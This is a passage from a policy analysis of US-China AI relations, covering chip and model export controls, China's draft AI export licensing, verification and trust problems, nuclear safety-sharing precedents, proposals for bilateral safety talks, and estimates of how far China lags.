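American controls on China began with the machines that make chips. In 2019 the United States stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, and in October 2022 it banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips, according to Asia Times (2026). A year later it extended the restrictions to some older lithography machines.

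Since then, Washington has both loosened and tightened its policy. Around the time of the Beijing summit, it reportedly cleared about ten major buyers to purchase Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's newest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Some members of Congress want to write stricter limits into law.

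The United States also controls some models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes US export controls, including the June suspension of two Anthropic models, as a de facto licensing system.

China is building its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in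 advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft gives China something to offer in a bargain, since Beijing could grant or refuse licences for China's best models. The draft also makes it harder for Beijing to argue that export controls are wrong in principle.

### Rivalry and military use

A government may turn down a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains.

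Suppose a deal is worth 6 units to the United States and 10 to China (the numbers are invented). If the United States counts each unit of Chinese gain as a loss of 0.5 units, the deal is still worth 1 unit to it, but if it counts each as a loss of 0.7, the deal is worth −1 and it refuses. Trump's view seems closer to the second case. He said in July, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win."

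But China will get much of this technology anyway. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that export controls have slowed China but can only delay its getting very powerful AI. If China would soon gain 8 of the 10 units without a deal, the deal adds only 2. Even counting Chinese gains at 0.7, Washington would then be 4.6 units better off.

Supporters of strict controls can reply that a delay of a year or two might decide the race. This is a strong argument against selling China the newest chips, but a much weaker one against sharing something that China will soon have anyway or that helps both countries equally.

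Military use would be a problem even if Washington did not mind China getting richer. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in Chinese software can also find flaws in American software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls such access "politically radioactive".

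The United States could share software repairs without sharing the model. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay to fix flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which would protect everyone who uses that software, including people in China. A published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, so users would have to install it quickly. The repairs would also be a poor reward in a bargain, because the United States could not withhold them from China without withholding them from everyone else.

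Hosted access would be easier to withdraw, but China may not want it, because the supplier could monitor how China uses the model and switch it off at any time. MacCarthy reports that the Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of fears of American surveillance.

### Could either side trust the other?

Neither country would want to hold back while the other carried on in secret. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that problems of verification and trust already complicate dialogue on nuclear weapons.

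Brundage and Werner think the two countries would probably have to verify an AI agreement by tracking computing power. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could begin with experts from both countries trying out monitoring equipment in an unimportant data centre.

Such checks may become harder with time. Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips in other countries, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) of a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The United States could ask those countries and their data-centre companies for records. As Huawei's chips improve, more training could move to China, where any inspection would need Beijing's consent.

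China has doubts too. People whom Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but did not believe that the United States would honour an agreement. American chip policy in 2026 gave them some reason for doubt. A Chinese company that closed its own chip project because Washington had promised it Nvidia chips would be in serious trouble if the same president or a later one changed the policy.

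Graylin suggests steps that need less trust, such as a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of safety tests that both countries recognise. The precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies.

Graylin also makes a suggestion closer to a technology-sharing agreement, that the United States take a few less sensitive Chinese companies off its restriction lists as a conditional trial. This was the most frequent request Graylin heard in Shanghai, ahead of access to TSMC's chip factories. Washington could easily put a company back on the list if China broke the deal. Sceptics object that the United States would be trading real capability for goodwill. That objection would be weaker if each removal depended on something inspectors could check, such as a developer allowing outside tests of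 its next model.

### Politics and private owners

Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A formal treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the US Senate.

According to Asia Times, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted before the September summit that it would produce only "toothless risk management clauses". Chen thought Trump was using the talks to help his party in the November elections and would return to containing China afterwards. Events have partly supported Chen's view. Trump met Xi again after the elections, but the tighter chip restrictions came at about the same time.

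Politics also limits what China will accept. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators think of AI safety mainly as control over information, and that most frontier developers do only what the rules require. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals to prevent loss of control of AI to make less progress than proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing it. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control suggest that China's leaders may take loss of control more seriously than its companies do.

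Several of the people Graylin met also argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because developers short of computing power can devote less of it to testing. This argument serves their interests, but the United States could check it by renting Chinese developers computing time in supervised data centres for safety tests alone, and stopping if they used it for anything else. Some tests would still help the developers improve their models.

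Private ownership is a further obstacle. Washington can use export controls to stop a company from sharing its technology, but not to make it share. Companies also have different interests. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells to China, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could face stronger competitors because of those sales. Chinese developers rely increasingly on foreign customers, so they would lose income if Beijing agreed to limit the release of their models.

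Governments can deal with much of this by paying companies for computing time or model access and passing it on. That would make a bargain more expensive but not impossible. It is much harder to compensate for the loss of a lead over a rival.

### How the United States helped its nuclear rivals

The United States has helped rivals make dangerous technology safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses four cases to study when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Such technology prevents accidents and unauthorized use of weapons. A rival with safer weapons is less likely to start a war by mistake, but sharing the technology can reveal how the helper's own weapons work.

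Ding finds that sharing a technology depends heavily on how complex it is. Engineers can often copy a simple device once they know the idea behind it. A complex device also requires practical knowledge, which experts pass on by working closely together, and that close work makes it easier to give away secrets. Countries therefore need more trust between their experts before they can share complex technology.

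The best-known example of a simple device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly for the benefit of the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers could build their own locks without American blueprints. Later American locks were built into the weapon's design, so explaining them in detail would have revealed how the weapon itself worked.

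More complex cooperation became possible after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and American officials feared that Russia would lose control of its weapons. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992. Their scientists, some of whom already knew each other from the 1988 experiment, then worked together on protecting nuclear material. The United States also supplied armoured blankets for warheads, safer railway wagons and equipment for tracking material.

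China had much less success. In the 1990s the United States refused its request for help with weapon locks, fearing that this would reveal too much about American designs. The two countries' laboratories began working together on the security of nuclear material, but that ended in 1999 after allegations that China had stolen American weapon secrets. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. Official work there has since lapsed because of strategic competition, although experts from both countries met there unofficially in July 2026, according to NTI (2026).

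Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of their other differences. Russia in the 1990s was poor, relatively friendly and in urgent need of help, and the United States might have refused China even a simple device after a spying scandal. But Ding's explanation is plausible, and it offers a practical way to sort AI safety methods.

Some safety methods, such as an incident report form, a list of warning signs or a shutdown procedure, can be shared with little more than a written description. Others, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably or reading its internal workings, depend on details of the particular model, and engineers could hardly teach them without discussing how they built it. Some AI safety methods also make a model more capable, whereas nuclear locks do not make a bomb more powerful.

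RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the nuclear locks to suggest that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting. But it warns that later cooperation may depend on experts getting to know each other now, which is difficult if they avoid technical work. Experts could start with open-weight models, which both sides can already study. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved problem that would benefit from joint work.

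### What should the talks aim for?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official talks to remain modest. Experts would regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, particularly risks from cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. Each government would adopt whatever it found useful, without making its actions depend on the other's. The talks would not cover export controls or access to American models, and the United States would not offer more powerful chips in return for limits on Chinese open-source models.

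This could start quickly because neither side has to trust the other with much. But it works only for precautions each country would take anyway, not for restraint that requires sacrifice.

In his separate article, MacCarthy goes further and proposes testing all models for safety before release. American websites and cloud companies would carry Chinese open-source models only if the models passed, and China might adopt similar tests or rely on the American ones. Access to a market would then depend on safety, much as it does in aviation, and neither country would have to hand over chips. But if Washington controlled the tests, China could reasonably suspect it of using them to protect American companies.

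Chinese officials and scholars want more openness. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, calls for joint discussions of safety testing and warns against viewing all AI governance as containment. Sun suggests sharing open-source technology and basic algorithms with poorer countries through the United Nations. These proposals treat sharing as good in itself, so they would widen access without giving anyone a new reason to accept safety limits.

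Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to preserve the largest possible American lead, but also supports separate safety talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he hopes the talks will produce some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI. China would remain cut off from American technology under this plan, so it would accept limits only if it valued American restraint or feared an AI disaster enough.

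The draft superintelligence treaty from Scher and colleagues would require much stricter limits on both countries before either could expect any reward. Putting limits first avoids supplying a rival that is still racing. But unless both countries stop at the same time under inspection, one has to take the first big risk, as in the Baruch Plan. A bargain might instead begin with a small exchange, such as removing one company from a restriction list in return for one set of outside tests.

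### How far behind is China?

Stafford and Trager's model suggests that a technology bargain often needs a moderate gap between leader and laggard. Estimates of the American lead vary widely depending on what people measure.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Huxiu, compares models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The leading American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points, and the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, scored 1,464. A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. The 2.7% gap that Huxiu also cites means little because the scale has no natural zero.

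These scores are older than Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. They are based on which answers people like best, which may reveal little about how well a model can do research or break into computers. In a September ranking, American models held the first six places, and seven or eight of the top 20 were Chinese. The German Marshall Fund doubts that Chinese models will soon match Mythos 5, which suggests that the gap in hacking ability is wider.

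In 2025 Brundage and Werner wrote that Chinese models tended to match the best American ones some months later, which is consistent with Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month lag. Neither estimate covers the models that companies keep for their own use.

China is further behind in chips. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese contacts expected a usable domestic version of the most advanced lithography machines in roughly five years. Projections from the US Congress suggest that China could make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028.

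The two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Washington could look at chips and decide that its lead is safe enough without a deal, while Beijing looks at models and decides that it is close enough to keep racing. Both would then refuse a bargain even if, given the true gap, both would gain from it.

Some of the model's other conditions seem to hold, and Trump at least talks about the race as if the stakes were very high. But transformative AI may be close, and distillation weakens the leader's control over what the laggard learns. Above all, the laggard has to stop its own research, and nothing the two governments announced in Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen would make China do so.

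The gap between American and Chinese AI models might therefore suit a bargain, but several other conditions probably do not. This is very uncertain because nobody can convert months or test scores into the theoretical model's count of discoveries, and one unreleased system in either country could change the answer. A small exchange over testing requires much less, since neither country would have to stop its research and each could withdraw after a single broken promise without having lost much.
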